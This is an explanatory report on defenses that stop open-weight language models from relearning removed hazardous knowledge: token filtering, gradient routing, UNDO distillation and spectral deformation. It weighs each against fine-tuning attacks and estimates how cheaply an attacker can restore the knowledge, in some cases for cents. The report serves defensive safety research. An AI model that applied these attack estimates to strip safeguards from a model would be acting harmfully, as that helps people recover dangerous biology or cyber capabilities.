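The filter in *Deep Ignorance* keeps or discards whole documents, but much text on a dangerous subject appears in documents about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford use medicine as a harmless stand-in for such a subject. Only about 23 percent of their training documents contained no medical tokens, and about half the tokens in the documents their classifier marked as medical were not medical. They therefore tried filtering out single tokens. Another approach, gradient routing, trains on the unwanted text but confines what the model learns from it to weights that the developer then deletes.

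### How token filtering works

1. The developer labels a sample of text. Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, reads the sample, and a sparse autoencoder splits its activations into thousands of features that are easier to interpret. Rathi and Radford used Claude to pick out about 600 medical features. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of them, or if it activates one and sits next to a medical token.
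2. The developer trains a small classifier on 8.2 million labeled tokens. The classifier combines two language models of 224 million parameters, one reading forward and the other backward, because the words on both sides determine whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.
3. The classifier marks the medical tokens in the whole training set.
4. The main model trains without learning to predict the marked tokens. Under "loss masking", it can still read them as context. Under "removal", a blank placeholder replaces each one.

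Rathi and Radford don't total the compute this takes, but they give enough detail to estimate it. Their largest model has 1.8 billion parameters. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, the usual compute-optimal ratio, it trained on 36 billion tokens and took 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

| Item | FLOPs | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training the classifier's two language models | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 12% |
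| Running the classifier on the training set | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 8% |
| Total | 8.1 × 10¹⁹ | 20% |

Labeling the sample probably adds less than 1 percent. The total is a large share of training compute only because the main model is small. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, running the same classifier on the data would take 0.2 percent of training compute, and training the classifier would add almost nothing.

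Masked tokens also waste some compute, since the model processes them without learning to predict them. Special software can recover part of that compute. In *Unlocking Full Efficiency of Token Filtering in Large Language Model Training*, Chai and colleagues cut training time by up to 34.7 percent when they filtered half the tokens. A developer can't save much by filtering only the later part of training, because starting the filter 40 percent of the way through made it about ten times less effective.

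Token filtering did little damage to permitted subjects. The 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical exams but lost only a little accuracy in biology and none in other sciences. They were also easier to train to refuse only medical questions than a model trained on filtered documents. After refusal training, the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions.

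### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

The best-known result in the paper is that token removal makes training 7,000 times less efficient on medical text. Rathi and Radford calculate this by comparing a filtered model with unfiltered models that trained for less:

- slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, token removal gives a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, and document filtering gives about 30 times. Both slowdowns grow with model size. At a slowdown of 7,000, the filtered model, trained with 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, is only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 5.7 × 10¹⁶. The smallest models in the comparison have 61 million parameters and should have taken about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to train, so the 7,000 figure seems to come from extrapolating the curve down to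 about an eighth of their compute.

This measures how little medicine the model learned, and doesn't directly measure how hard medicine is to teach it afterward. An attacker can't need 7,000 times the training compute, because they could train a new model on unfiltered data with the original amount. Fine-tuning the filtered model should take far less, because it has already learned grammar, general science and some biology, and the attacker can train it on medical text alone instead of a mixture of web pages that only sometimes cover medicine.

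The slowdown also depends heavily on how much the unfiltered model learned about the subject. In an experiment with more specialized subjects, each 0.25 percent of the training data, a 200-million-parameter model with those subjects removed did as well on them as an ordinary model 69 percent of the way through training, a slowdown of about 1.4 times. Text on biological weapons is presumably rare too, so a developer shouldn't expect a slowdown of thousands of times.

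### Relearning medicine

Rathi and Radford also measured recovery directly by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model, using whichever learning rate took the fewest steps. At 1.8 billion parameters, recovery took 3 times as many tokens after loss masking as after RMU unlearning, and 13 times as many after token removal. Token removal was about nine times as resistant to recovery as document filtering.

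They plot the token counts without listing them, so D/A can only be estimated. Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model, with 1.03 billion parameters, recovered after 100,000 tokens of similar text. If document filtering gave the same result here, an attacker would need about 900,000 tokens to overcome token removal, or a minute and a half on one GPU, and D/A would be roughly 8,500. The two teams filtered different amounts of text, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the ratio would still be poor.

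Although filtering caused a greater slowdown on medicine in larger models, full recovery took a smaller share of the compute used to train them. This share also fell with model size for RMU, and it fell faster than for filtering.

### Steering knowledge into weights that the developer deletes

Filtering depends on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, and adding even a small number of random errors made filtering much less effective. Gradient routing is meant to handle text that the classifier misses. Cloud and colleagues introduced the general method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). It uses the label on each piece of training data to control which weights that data can change. A forum post, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, describes a version called "expand, route, ablate", in which the developer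 adds new parts to the network, directs the unwanted knowledge into them and removes them after training.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each layer, they reserved a small group of weights for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately. The treatment of an article depends on its label:

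- *Biology.* The whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- *Confidently not biology* (10 percent of the other articles). The reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- *Everything else.* Training proceeds normally, and any weight can change.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

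Some biology inevitably slips into the articles that get normal training, but once the labeled articles have made the reserved weights good at biology, most of what the model learns from unlabeled biology also goes into them. Shilov and colleagues measured how much still leaks by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled, a 64-million-parameter model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. After the deletion, its Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so 0.7 percent had leaked. A filter that missed the same text would leak all of it. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

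The overhead appears as weaker performance. On general subjects, the SGTM model matched an ordinary model trained with 5 percent less compute (the paper also gives this as 6 percent). On medicine, chemistry and earth science, which neighbor biology, it matched one trained with 38 percent less. Shilov and colleagues compared it with two filters. On the neighboring subjects, the equivalent reduction in compute was 7 percent for the weak filter, which removed biology articles, and 67 percent for the strict filter, which also removed articles on the neighboring subjects. Both filters improved general knowledge because the freed compute went to training on other articles.

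### How long biology took to relearn

Shilov and colleagues tested recovery by fine-tuning each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning used the same batch size as pretraining, which took 9,689 steps, so dividing the number of fine-tuning steps by 9,689 gives recovery compute as a share of pretraining compute.

| Method | Steps to full recovery | Biology tokens | Recovery fraction |
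|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.5% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 3.4% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 3.6% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 3.6% |

These figures give a rare D/A in which the attack succeeded and both sides used the same unit:

- D ≈ 5 to 6 percent of 9,689 steps ≈ 480 to 580 steps
- D/A ≈ 480 / 350 to 580 / 350 ≈ 1.4 to 1.7

If D is based on the 38 percent loss in neighboring subjects, the ratio is about 10. Labeling isn't included, because Wikipedia's own classification service supplied the topics.

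A recovery fraction of 3.6 percent is also high, about 65 times the share that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood. But the model was tiny, and training it took the equivalent of 22 GPU-hours at 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. At that rate, the attack took 47 minutes and cost about $2.30. The attacker also needed about half as much biology text as the unfiltered model saw during training. A larger model that learns more from each example might need a much smaller proportion.

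The table gives little reason to choose SGTM to increase the compute an attacker needs. Recovery took nearly as long with the weak filter, which used no extra training compute and did much less damage to knowledge of medicine and chemistry. SGTM's advantage is that it removes more biology when the labels are unreliable. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early to match SGTM's general knowledge, SGTM still took about as long to recover as the weak filter, so its resistance doesn't come just from being a weaker model.

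### One training run, several models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module and updates the shared weights half the time. On general text, the model sometimes runs with a random module switched on, so it learns to work with or without one. Deleting a module removes most of what the model learned about that subject.

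GRAM can produce the equivalent of five differently filtered models for the training compute of one. This saving doesn't help a developer who is releasing a single open-weight model and needs only one filtered model, unless they also want to keep a full version for vetted virologists, in which case filtering would take two training runs. The developer then has to keep the deleted modules secret, because restoring one returns the ability to roughly its original level.

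Routing again helps most when labels are incomplete. Roland and colleagues hid half the labels while training a 400-million-parameter model. With GRAM, the model knew as much about the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for filtering. A developer using GRAM could therefore label less of the data. However, the researchers hid labels at random, and a real classifier is likely to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly.

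GRAM hasn't been tried in practice. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used it in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Does the attacker's cost grow with the model?

Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the widest range in this line of work. With both filtering and GRAM, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects and regained less of the difference under attack. But the attacker's data did not grow with the models, so these results don't establish that recovery compute grows while the defender's percentage overhead stays constant. Every attack used 512 sequences, about 500,000 tokens per subject, which was about a fifth of the ordinary model's training text on each subject at the smallest size and 0.2 percent at the largest. They acknowledge this shrinking share, but they didn't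 continue the attacks to full recovery, so A and D/A are unknown. They also caution that the comparison is relative, and that larger models remain better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

For a defense that takes a fixed percentage of training compute, the ratio depends on just two numbers:

- D/A = overhead percentage / recovery fraction

SGTM has a 5 percent overhead, and the attacker's cost grows as fast as the defender's only if the recovery fraction stays constant as models grow. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the overhead would be about 100,000 GPU-hours, or $300,000. The attacker's cost would depend on how the 254-million-parameter result carries over to the larger model.

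| What stays the same as the model grows | Tokens in the attack | Attack cost | D/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recovery fraction, 3.6% | 540 billion | $217,000 | 1.4 |
| The number of tokens | 184 million | $73 | 4,100 |

The available evidence suggests that the attack requiring less compute is more likely to be enough. Rathi and Radford's recovery fraction fell as model size increased, and Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models needed about 100,000 tokens at every size tested. Half of the 540 billion tokens would have to be biology text, far more than anyone could collect on a narrow subject. But Shilov and colleagues measured SGTM's recovery at only one model size, so nobody knows where it falls between these extremes.

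Token filtering follows a different rule because, as with document filtering, the classifier needn't grow with the main model. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the cost of running Rathi and Radford's classifier gives:

- D/A ≈ 3 billion / number of tokens needed for recovery

Model size cancels out, so the ratio improves only if larger models take more tokens to recover.

All of these models are far smaller than the ones that developers now release. The last row below is a hypothetical model for comparison.

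| Experiment | Largest model | Training tokens | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM on Wikipedia | 254 million | 5 billion | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Token filtering | 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁰ |
| GRAM | 5 billion | 100 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| Large open-weight model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The largest experiment used about 1/2,000 of the compute in the last row, and the only experiment with a published token count for full recovery used about 1/800,000. The trends may not continue to that scale. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective again at large scale if capable models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses or from documents they find with a search tool.

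Someone could close part of the gap by continuing the attack on Roland and colleagues' existing 5-billion-parameter model with more virology text until the model fully recovers. Even if that took 3.6 percent of training compute, it would need about 300 GPU-hours and cost about $900.

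## Distilling an unlearned model into a partly reset copy: UNDO

Filtering and gradient routing have to be in place before training starts. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model can train a new model on filtered data at full price, or unlearn the ability for a few dollars, though an attacker can reverse the unlearning for less. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for an option between these two. In their method, the developer builds the safeguard by distillation, which means training a student model to imitate a teacher. Attackers can also use distillation to get around safeguards.

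### Same outputs, different weights

Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean standing in for dangerous knowledge. They trained another model, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then distilled the oracle into two students, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights.

Both students matched the oracle's outputs almost exactly, on Korean as well as English. When fine-tuned on Korean, the student that started as the bilingual model regained the language quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. The result was the same for a model with 300 million parameters when the task was to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

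Many unlearning methods train a finished model to match the outputs of one that never learned the material. The first student matched such outputs almost perfectly, but the material was still easy to restore, so improving this training is unlikely to help.

In practice a developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. MaxEnt, one of the three unlearning methods they used, trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over the vocabulary on forbidden text. In 100 steps it raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 expected from guessing uniformly over Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

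With all three methods, students that started from random weights relearned more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. RMU did worst on arithmetic, where its teacher still got 6.8 percent of multiplication and division problems right and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62 percent.

### Why imitation can leave knowledge behind

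At each token, the student tries to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token:

- loss = sum over the vocabulary of p(teacher) × log(p(teacher) / p(student))

The unlearned teacher's weights still hold most of its knowledge of Korean, but the student trains only on the teacher's outputs. On Korean text those outputs are nearly uniform, so the student can match them without learning any Korean. *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, a forum post about the work, compares this to students who learn no algebra from a teacher who pretends not to know it.

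The comparison with data filtering fails if the teacher passes on what it was meant to unlearn. The team made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and then distilled it, and the student relearned the ability easily. Filtering those stories out of the training data would have prevented this. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that a student trained on a teacher's full probabilities can learn memorized facts missing from its own training set. Those teachers hadn't been trained to suppress the facts, so the result is weaker evidence that an unlearned teacher would pass them on.

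Lee, the lead author, gives a further explanation based on subliminal learning in a later personal post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it. Lee writes that this happens only when both models started from the same weights, so a freshly initialized student should not acquire the teacher's hidden traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that the effect occurs mainly between models with the same initial weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found it between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures. Random weights therefore don't guarantee that the student won't acquire hidden traits. The relearning tests are better evidence for the defense than this explanation.

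### Unlearn, add noise, distill

Training a student from random weights takes about as much compute as training the original model. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) keeps part of the old weights to save some of that compute.

1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method to the finished model.
2. The developer copies the unlearned model and damages every weight in the copy.
3. The damaged copy trains to imitate the undamaged unlearned model until it works again.

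The formula for the damage is:

- perturbed weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × N

N is a set of random values like those used to initialize a new network, β sets their size, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. The copy is unchanged at α = 0 and completely random when α and β are both 1. Lee and colleagues mostly used β = 0.1, so at α = 0.6 each new weight is 40 percent of the old one plus 6 percent of a random value. β made little difference, and even β = 0, which only shrinks the weights, can work. Resistance and the compute needed for training depend mainly on α.

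The text for the third step needs no labels. In the language experiment, half of this text was Korean, and the copy learned to imitate the teacher's uninformed guesses on it. Only the unlearning step needs labeled examples, which made up less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

Distillation stopped when the copy reached 95 percent of the teacher's performance on permitted material, or after one pass through the pretraining data. Some ability can be lost at each stage. For example, unlearning lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5 to 79.5 percent, so a copy that reached 95 percent of the teacher's accuracy would score about 75.5 percent.

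A low α may have another drawback. It damages the copy only lightly, so the student starts very close to its teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes a theory that a student will acquire its teacher's traits if it starts close enough to the teacher.

### The compute curve

Lee and colleagues ran UNDO at eleven values of α between 0.1 and 0.8, with five random seeds, and plotted the resistance gained against the training required:

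- robustness = (UNDO's score − unlearned model's score) / (filtered model's score − unlearned model's score)
- compute = UNDO's training steps / training steps for the filtered model

The scores measure the forbidden ability after a relearning attack. On the robustness scale, 0 means the extra training achieved nothing, and 1 means the model resists relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data.

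| Compute, as a share of full retraining | Robustness |
|---|---|
| 0 (unlearning alone) | 0 |
| About 30% | About 0.5 |
| 60–80% (strongest setting) | About 1 |

The middle row comes from the discussion under the forum post, where a commenter and a member of the team both used those figures. The first half of the gain takes about 30 percent of the compute for full retraining, and the second half takes another 30 to 50 percent. A few percent of the compute does not provide most of the protection. The commenter had hoped that 1 percent would give near-perfect robustness and called the actual requirement "brutally expensive".

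The curves for the two tasks have different shapes. For language, robustness rises roughly in a straight line, with noticeable gains from α = 0.2 onward. At α = 0.6, distillation took about 35 percent of the pretraining data, and a straight line would put robustness near 0.5.

In arithmetic, meaningful gains began only at about α = 0.55. The curve is still steepest at the start when plotted against compute, probably because a lightly damaged copy takes so few steps to repair that all the useless settings fall near zero compute. Repair at α = 0.6 took about 20 percent of the pretraining data. A developer who chose α = 0.3 for arithmetic because it had worked for Korean would have spent compute on the repair and got almost no protection. Developers have to find the right setting by running experiments on the subject in question, and the curve doesn't include the compute for those experiments.

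The vertical axis of the language plot measures how much ability an attack of fixed size restores, not how much larger the attack would need to be to restore all of it. The straight line therefore doesn't show that attacker compute rises in proportion to defender compute. The axis also measures UNDO relative to filtering, which itself gives only limited protection. In arithmetic, even the filtered model, which had never trained on multiplication and division, reached about 50 percent accuracy after an attack of 2 million tokens. At 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second and $3 per GPU-hour, such an attack on a model of that size takes 35 seconds and costs 3 cents.

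The horizontal axis leaves something out as well. It counts the student's training steps, but the teacher also has to process every token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the approximate cost:

- FLOPs ≈ tokens × (3 × student's forward pass + 1 × teacher's forward pass)

UNDO's teacher is the same size as its student, so running the teacher adds a third to the compute of each distillation step. At the strongest setting, distillation takes 60 to 80 percent as many steps as retraining but 80 to 107 percent as much compute, which removes at least half of the saving. This conversion from steps to compute is sound for arithmetic, where pretraining and distillation used the same batch size, but less certain for language, where the listed batch sizes differ.

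### The ratio at α = 0.6

Lee and colleagues chose α = 0.6 to compare UNDO with other defenses, which makes it a convenient setting for estimating D/A.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million |
| Tokens for distillation | 700 million | 20 million |
| The same, with the teacher's share added | 930 million | 27 million |
| Tokens in one 500-step attack | 8.2 million | 1.9 million |
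| D/A | about 110 | about 14 |

The language defense costs about $4.70, and one attack costs 4 cents. The ratio for language is half as large if the 35 percent refers to the filtered model's one billion tokens rather than the bilingual model's two billion. Unlearning itself adds almost nothing to D.

Both ratios are upper limits for full recovery, because the attacks ended before they had fully restored the ability. Lee and colleagues also made the tests demanding by running each attack at ten learning rates and recording the best result at every point. Counting the compute for all ten runs would lower the ratios to about 11 and 1.4.

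The extra compute did make UNDO more resistant than methods that use less. MaxEnt alone quickly lost its effect under attack. RepNoise and SAM (sharpness-aware minimization), which trains a model so that small changes to its weights have little effect on its outputs, did too, but to a lesser degree. UNDO outperformed all three after both 40 and 500 attack steps.

### A real model and the WMDP questions

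The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Lee and colleagues unlearned the WMDP biology or cybersecurity material, then ran UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0. They could distill on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of the number Google used.

UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, with either MaxEnt or RMU as the unlearning method. But the model didn't fully recover from the damage, and stronger settings were much worse.

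| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the setting that had worked for Korean and arithmetic, Gemma was reduced to guessing. Even at α = 0.25, other defenses offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability, so UNDO's clear lead in the smaller experiments was gone. Lee and colleagues put this down to too little distillation, which is plausible but untested. (They also tried TAR and couldn't find settings that kept the model useful.)

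Each UNDO run took about seven hours on one H200, and a relearning run took eight minutes, including the time for testing.

- D / compute of one attack ≈ 420 minutes / 8 minutes ≈ 50

That is about $21 for the defender and 40 cents for the attacker. The true ratio could be higher or lower than 50, because the attacker's time includes testing and a full recovery might take longer than one run.

### The bill for a large model

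The compute needed to distill an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens depends on how distillation scales. At α = 0.6, the small language model needed 35 percent of its pretraining data, or 7 tokens per parameter. For the larger model, 35 percent of the pretraining data would be 5.25 trillion tokens, while 7 tokens per parameter would be 56 billion.

- 35 percent of the pretraining data: 5.3 trillion tokens, 930,000 GPU-hours, $2.8 million
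- 7 tokens per parameter: 56 billion tokens, 10,000 GPU-hours, $30,000

The lower figure is probably too optimistic, because a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has more to restore. Lee expects the amount of damage required to depend on the model's size, its training time and the ability being removed. One commenter thought distillation should take about 10 percent of pretraining compute, which would be $600,000 here. Companies may also have faster methods than the team did.

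How the attack scales is equally uncertain. The attack could still use 8.2 million tokens and cost about $3, or it could grow in proportion to the pretraining data and cost about $25,000.

| D/A for the 8-billion-parameter model | Attack costs $3 | Attack costs $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense costs $2.8 million | 850,000 | 110 |
| Defense costs $30,000 | 9,100 | 1.2 |

The experiments on filtered models support the $3 column, since the amount of text needed to restore them hardly grew with model size. UNDO at its best only matches filtering, so there is little reason to expect it to scale better.

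Full retraining of this model would cost about $6 million. On the straight-line curve, a developer who spends roughly half of that gets roughly half the robustness. A developer who plans ahead can do much better by filtering the pretraining documents, which takes less than 1 percent of training compute. UNDO makes the most sense for someone who already has the model and can't label the whole pretraining set. The commenter who objected to the price also disputed the labeling advantage, pointing out that a small labeled sample could be used to train a classifier to sort the rest.

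### When the developer was going to distill anyway

Many developers distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. If they apply unlearning to the large model first, the only extra compute is for the unlearning. In the language experiment, unlearning took 100 steps of four sequences, or about 1.6 million tokens if each step used as much English as Korean.

- D/A ≈ 1.6 million / 8.2 million ≈ 0.2

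The developer uses a fifth of the compute that one attack takes, and the student's resistance can approach a filtered model's. This is a far better use of compute than UNDO. However, Lee and colleagues tested distillation into a randomly initialized student only on Korean and arithmetic, with students the same size as their teachers. The student also lacks whatever useful ability the teacher lost. And an attack still takes little compute in absolute terms, so the ratio of 0.2 reflects the developer's low compute use more than any large burden on the attacker.

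### Damaging fewer weights

UNDO damages all the weights equally, so most of the compute goes to repairing abilities that nobody wanted to remove. Several readers of the forum post suggested aiming the noise at the weights that matter most for the forbidden subject. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this idea in *Distance Is Not Enough*. Across 30 unlearned models, the distance the weights had moved had a correlation of only −0.36 with the amount of knowledge an attack restored. A score for changing weights important to the forbidden text, while sparing those important to permitted text, had a correlation of −0.78.

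They then set such weights to zero in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which requires no training. The WMDP cybersecurity score fell from 58.3 to 42.9 percent, and was 41.7 percent after an attack that fine-tuned the model only on permitted text. The same attack on an RMU-protected model raised the score from 47.9 to 55.2 percent. Zeroing the weights also lowered MMLU, a measure of general ability, from 78.8 to 66.8 percent, but the attack on this model raised it to 70.7 percent. In effect, the attack repaired some of the damage without restoring the cybersecurity knowledge, which is also the aim of UNDO's third step.

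An attacker who has forbidden text is a harder test, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is weaker in that case. They ran this attack on a 1-billion-parameter model that had unlearned facts about fictitious people. A measure of how much forgotten text the model could reproduce rose from 0.10 to 0.20, compared with 0.11 to 0.74 after unlearning with RMU.

If targeted damage followed by a short repair held up on large models, D could fall from a third of pretraining to a tiny fraction of it. Lee doubts that so little compute will be enough, arguing in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that networks don't store abilities in separable pieces, so robust removal takes compute proportional to how much of the network has to change. On this view, enough damage is necessary for robust unlearning but doesn't guarantee it. Qwen's 12-point drop on MMLU suggests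 that its cybersecurity knowledge was at least partly entangled with its other knowledge.

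## Reshaping weights so that fine-tuning converges slowly

UNDO damages a model's weights and then spends compute repairing them. A developer can instead change the weights so that the model's outputs stay the same but any later training is slower. This takes seconds, so in theory it has a better ratio of defender to attacker compute than any defense that involves training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents one such defense, spectral deformation (SpecDef), and then proves that an informed attacker can overcome it and every other defense that works the same way.

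### Why one steep direction slows everything down

Suppose fine-tuning has to minimize the loss of a model with only two weights, x and y:

- loss = ½ × (s × x² + y²)

The loss is lowest at x = 0 and y = 0, and s sets how sharply it curves in the x direction. With a learning rate of η, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by (1 − ηs) and y by (1 − η). If η is larger than 2/s, x overshoots zero by more each step and training diverges. At η = 1/s, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only a fraction 1/s per step.

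| Steepness s | Steps until y falls to 1% of its starting value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 100 | 459 |
| 10,000 | about 46,000 |

A steep direction in the loss limits the learning rate, so moving along a shallow direction takes a very long time. A developer who can add a steep direction can therefore slow down an attacker who needs to move along a shallow one.

### Same outputs, steeper loss

A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts, called singular values, in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the few largest singular values by a factor α, then adds a layer that shrinks the same directions by α.

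With single numbers in place of matrices, a layer that doubles its input might change like this when α = 10,000:

- before: output = 1 × (2 × input)
- after: output = 0.0001 × (20,000 × input)

The output is the same, but during training it is now far more sensitive to changes in the left weight than in the right. For an input of 1, adding 0.001 to the left weight used to change the output by 0.002 and now changes it by 20. Adding 0.001 to the right weight used to change the output by 0.001 and now changes it by one ten-millionth. With a squared-error loss, the ratio between the two curvatures rises from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁶, a factor of α⁴.

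Sakamoto and colleagues prove a similar result for full matrices, where the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the scaling. They also trained a small example with a scaling of 100 at three learning rates. Plain gradient descent diverged at the two larger rates and stalled at the smallest. Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size for each weight, converged at all three, but more slowly than without the scaling. Most attackers would use Adam or something like it, so the two-weight example exaggerates the slowdown they would see.

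SpecDef calculates its new weights directly. This avoids what Sakamoto and colleagues call a self-defeating approach: using optimization to search for weights that resist optimization.

### The bound on the number of steps

The standard formulas for the number of training steps depend on the distance to the target weights, the precision required and the curvature of the loss. Rosati and colleagues see little hope of increasing the distance, because a pretrained model already starts close to weights that suit most tasks. They also rule out trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum, since such traps are rare in large networks and hard to find. That leaves curvature:

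- ordinary gradient descent: steps = L² × distance² / ε²
- best possible gradient method: steps = √(2L × distance² / ε) − 1

L is a limit on how sharply the loss curves, and ε is the remaining error the attacker will accept. (The two formulas measure this error differently.) The main theorem in the defensive half of the paper links L to one weight matrix W:

- L ≥ largest curvature ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(W) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

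Here σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of W, which SpecDef multiplies by α. A and C stand for the other parts of the calculation, including the data, and the cosines measure how well these parts align with W. If they align poorly, a cosine can be close to zero and the bound guarantees very little. In tests on tiny networks, raising a singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the largest curvature from about 1.5 to 580.

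So if everything else stays fixed, L grows in proportion to α. The number of steps then grows as α² under the first formula and as √α under the second. At α = 10,000, these are increases by factors of 100 million and 100. The developer does no more work for a large α than for a small one.

Both formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, though an attack may need fewer. The second is the best that any gradient method can guarantee over a whole class of loss functions, but a particular model's loss may be easier to minimize than the worst in its class.

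### What the defense costs

Applying SpecDef to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, takes under 15 seconds and costs just over a cent. Applying it to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, takes 20 seconds, compared with 343 seconds for IMMA, a defense that trains the model against simulated fine-tuning.

The paper's fastest successful attack on an unlearned 8-billion-parameter Llama model gives a rough attacker's cost. It used 20 steps of 6 questions each. At 150 tokens per question and 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, that takes about 9 seconds. If α = 10,000 really multiplied the steps by 100, the attack would take about 15 minutes:

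- D/A ≈ 15 seconds / 860 seconds ≈ 0.02

Raising α to 100 million would multiply the attacker's steps by another 100 and bring the ratio down to 0.0002, still for a cent.

The 15-second figure excludes the test attacks the developer has to run to choose α and the layers. It also excludes the compute added each time someone runs the model. The inserted layers make the model bigger, up to twice its original size if the developer deforms every layer. For an 8-billion-parameter model that doubles in size, the extra layers use more compute than 15 seconds of GPU time after about 94,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

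SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, since it makes the loss steeper for every subject. When Rosati and colleagues tried quantizing a deformed model as a possible attack, the model immediately became numerically unstable. Presumably the same would happen if an honest user quantized the model to fit it onto a laptop.

Even at α = 1 billion, scores on four standard benchmarks of general ability changed by at most one point.

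### Attackers who don't know about the defense

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a Llama model that had unlearned the WMDP biology material using the ELM method. They deformed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. The attacks used five learning rates and three random seeds, and ran for up to 510 steps. Without SpecDef, the model reached 60 percent on held-out biology questions in about 25 to 120 steps. With α = 10,000, all 15 attacks failed.

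The attacks failed because the model broke, usually by the first check after 10 steps. Rosati and colleagues count a run as broken when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, has doubled. They stopped each run at that point, so the results don't show whether more training could have restored the model. The step formulas don't describe these runs either, because they assume a learning rate small enough for steady progress. At large α, the only such rates are so small that the updates have no practical effect. We therefore don't know how much the defense multiplied the attacker's compute in these tests.

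The amount of deformation needed varied by task. On GPT-OSS-20B, α = 10,000 was enough to stop a LoRA attack on the model's refusals. When the attack trained the Llama model on harmful answers, only α = 1 million broke every run at every learning rate. When Stable Diffusion with nudity removed was fine-tuned to bring it back, there were 311 detections of nudity in the unprotected model, 128 with IMMA and none with SpecDef. In a related test on an erased painting style, some of the strong settings made the model produce only black images.

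Too small an α can help the attacker. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a model already protected by RepNoise. At the lowest learning rate, RepNoise alone kept harmful answers to 10 percent after 2,597 steps. With SpecDef added at α = 1,000, 71 percent of answers were harmful after 40 steps, and the model still worked. This is probably because a moderately steeper loss gives larger gradients, which speed up training as long as it doesn't diverge.

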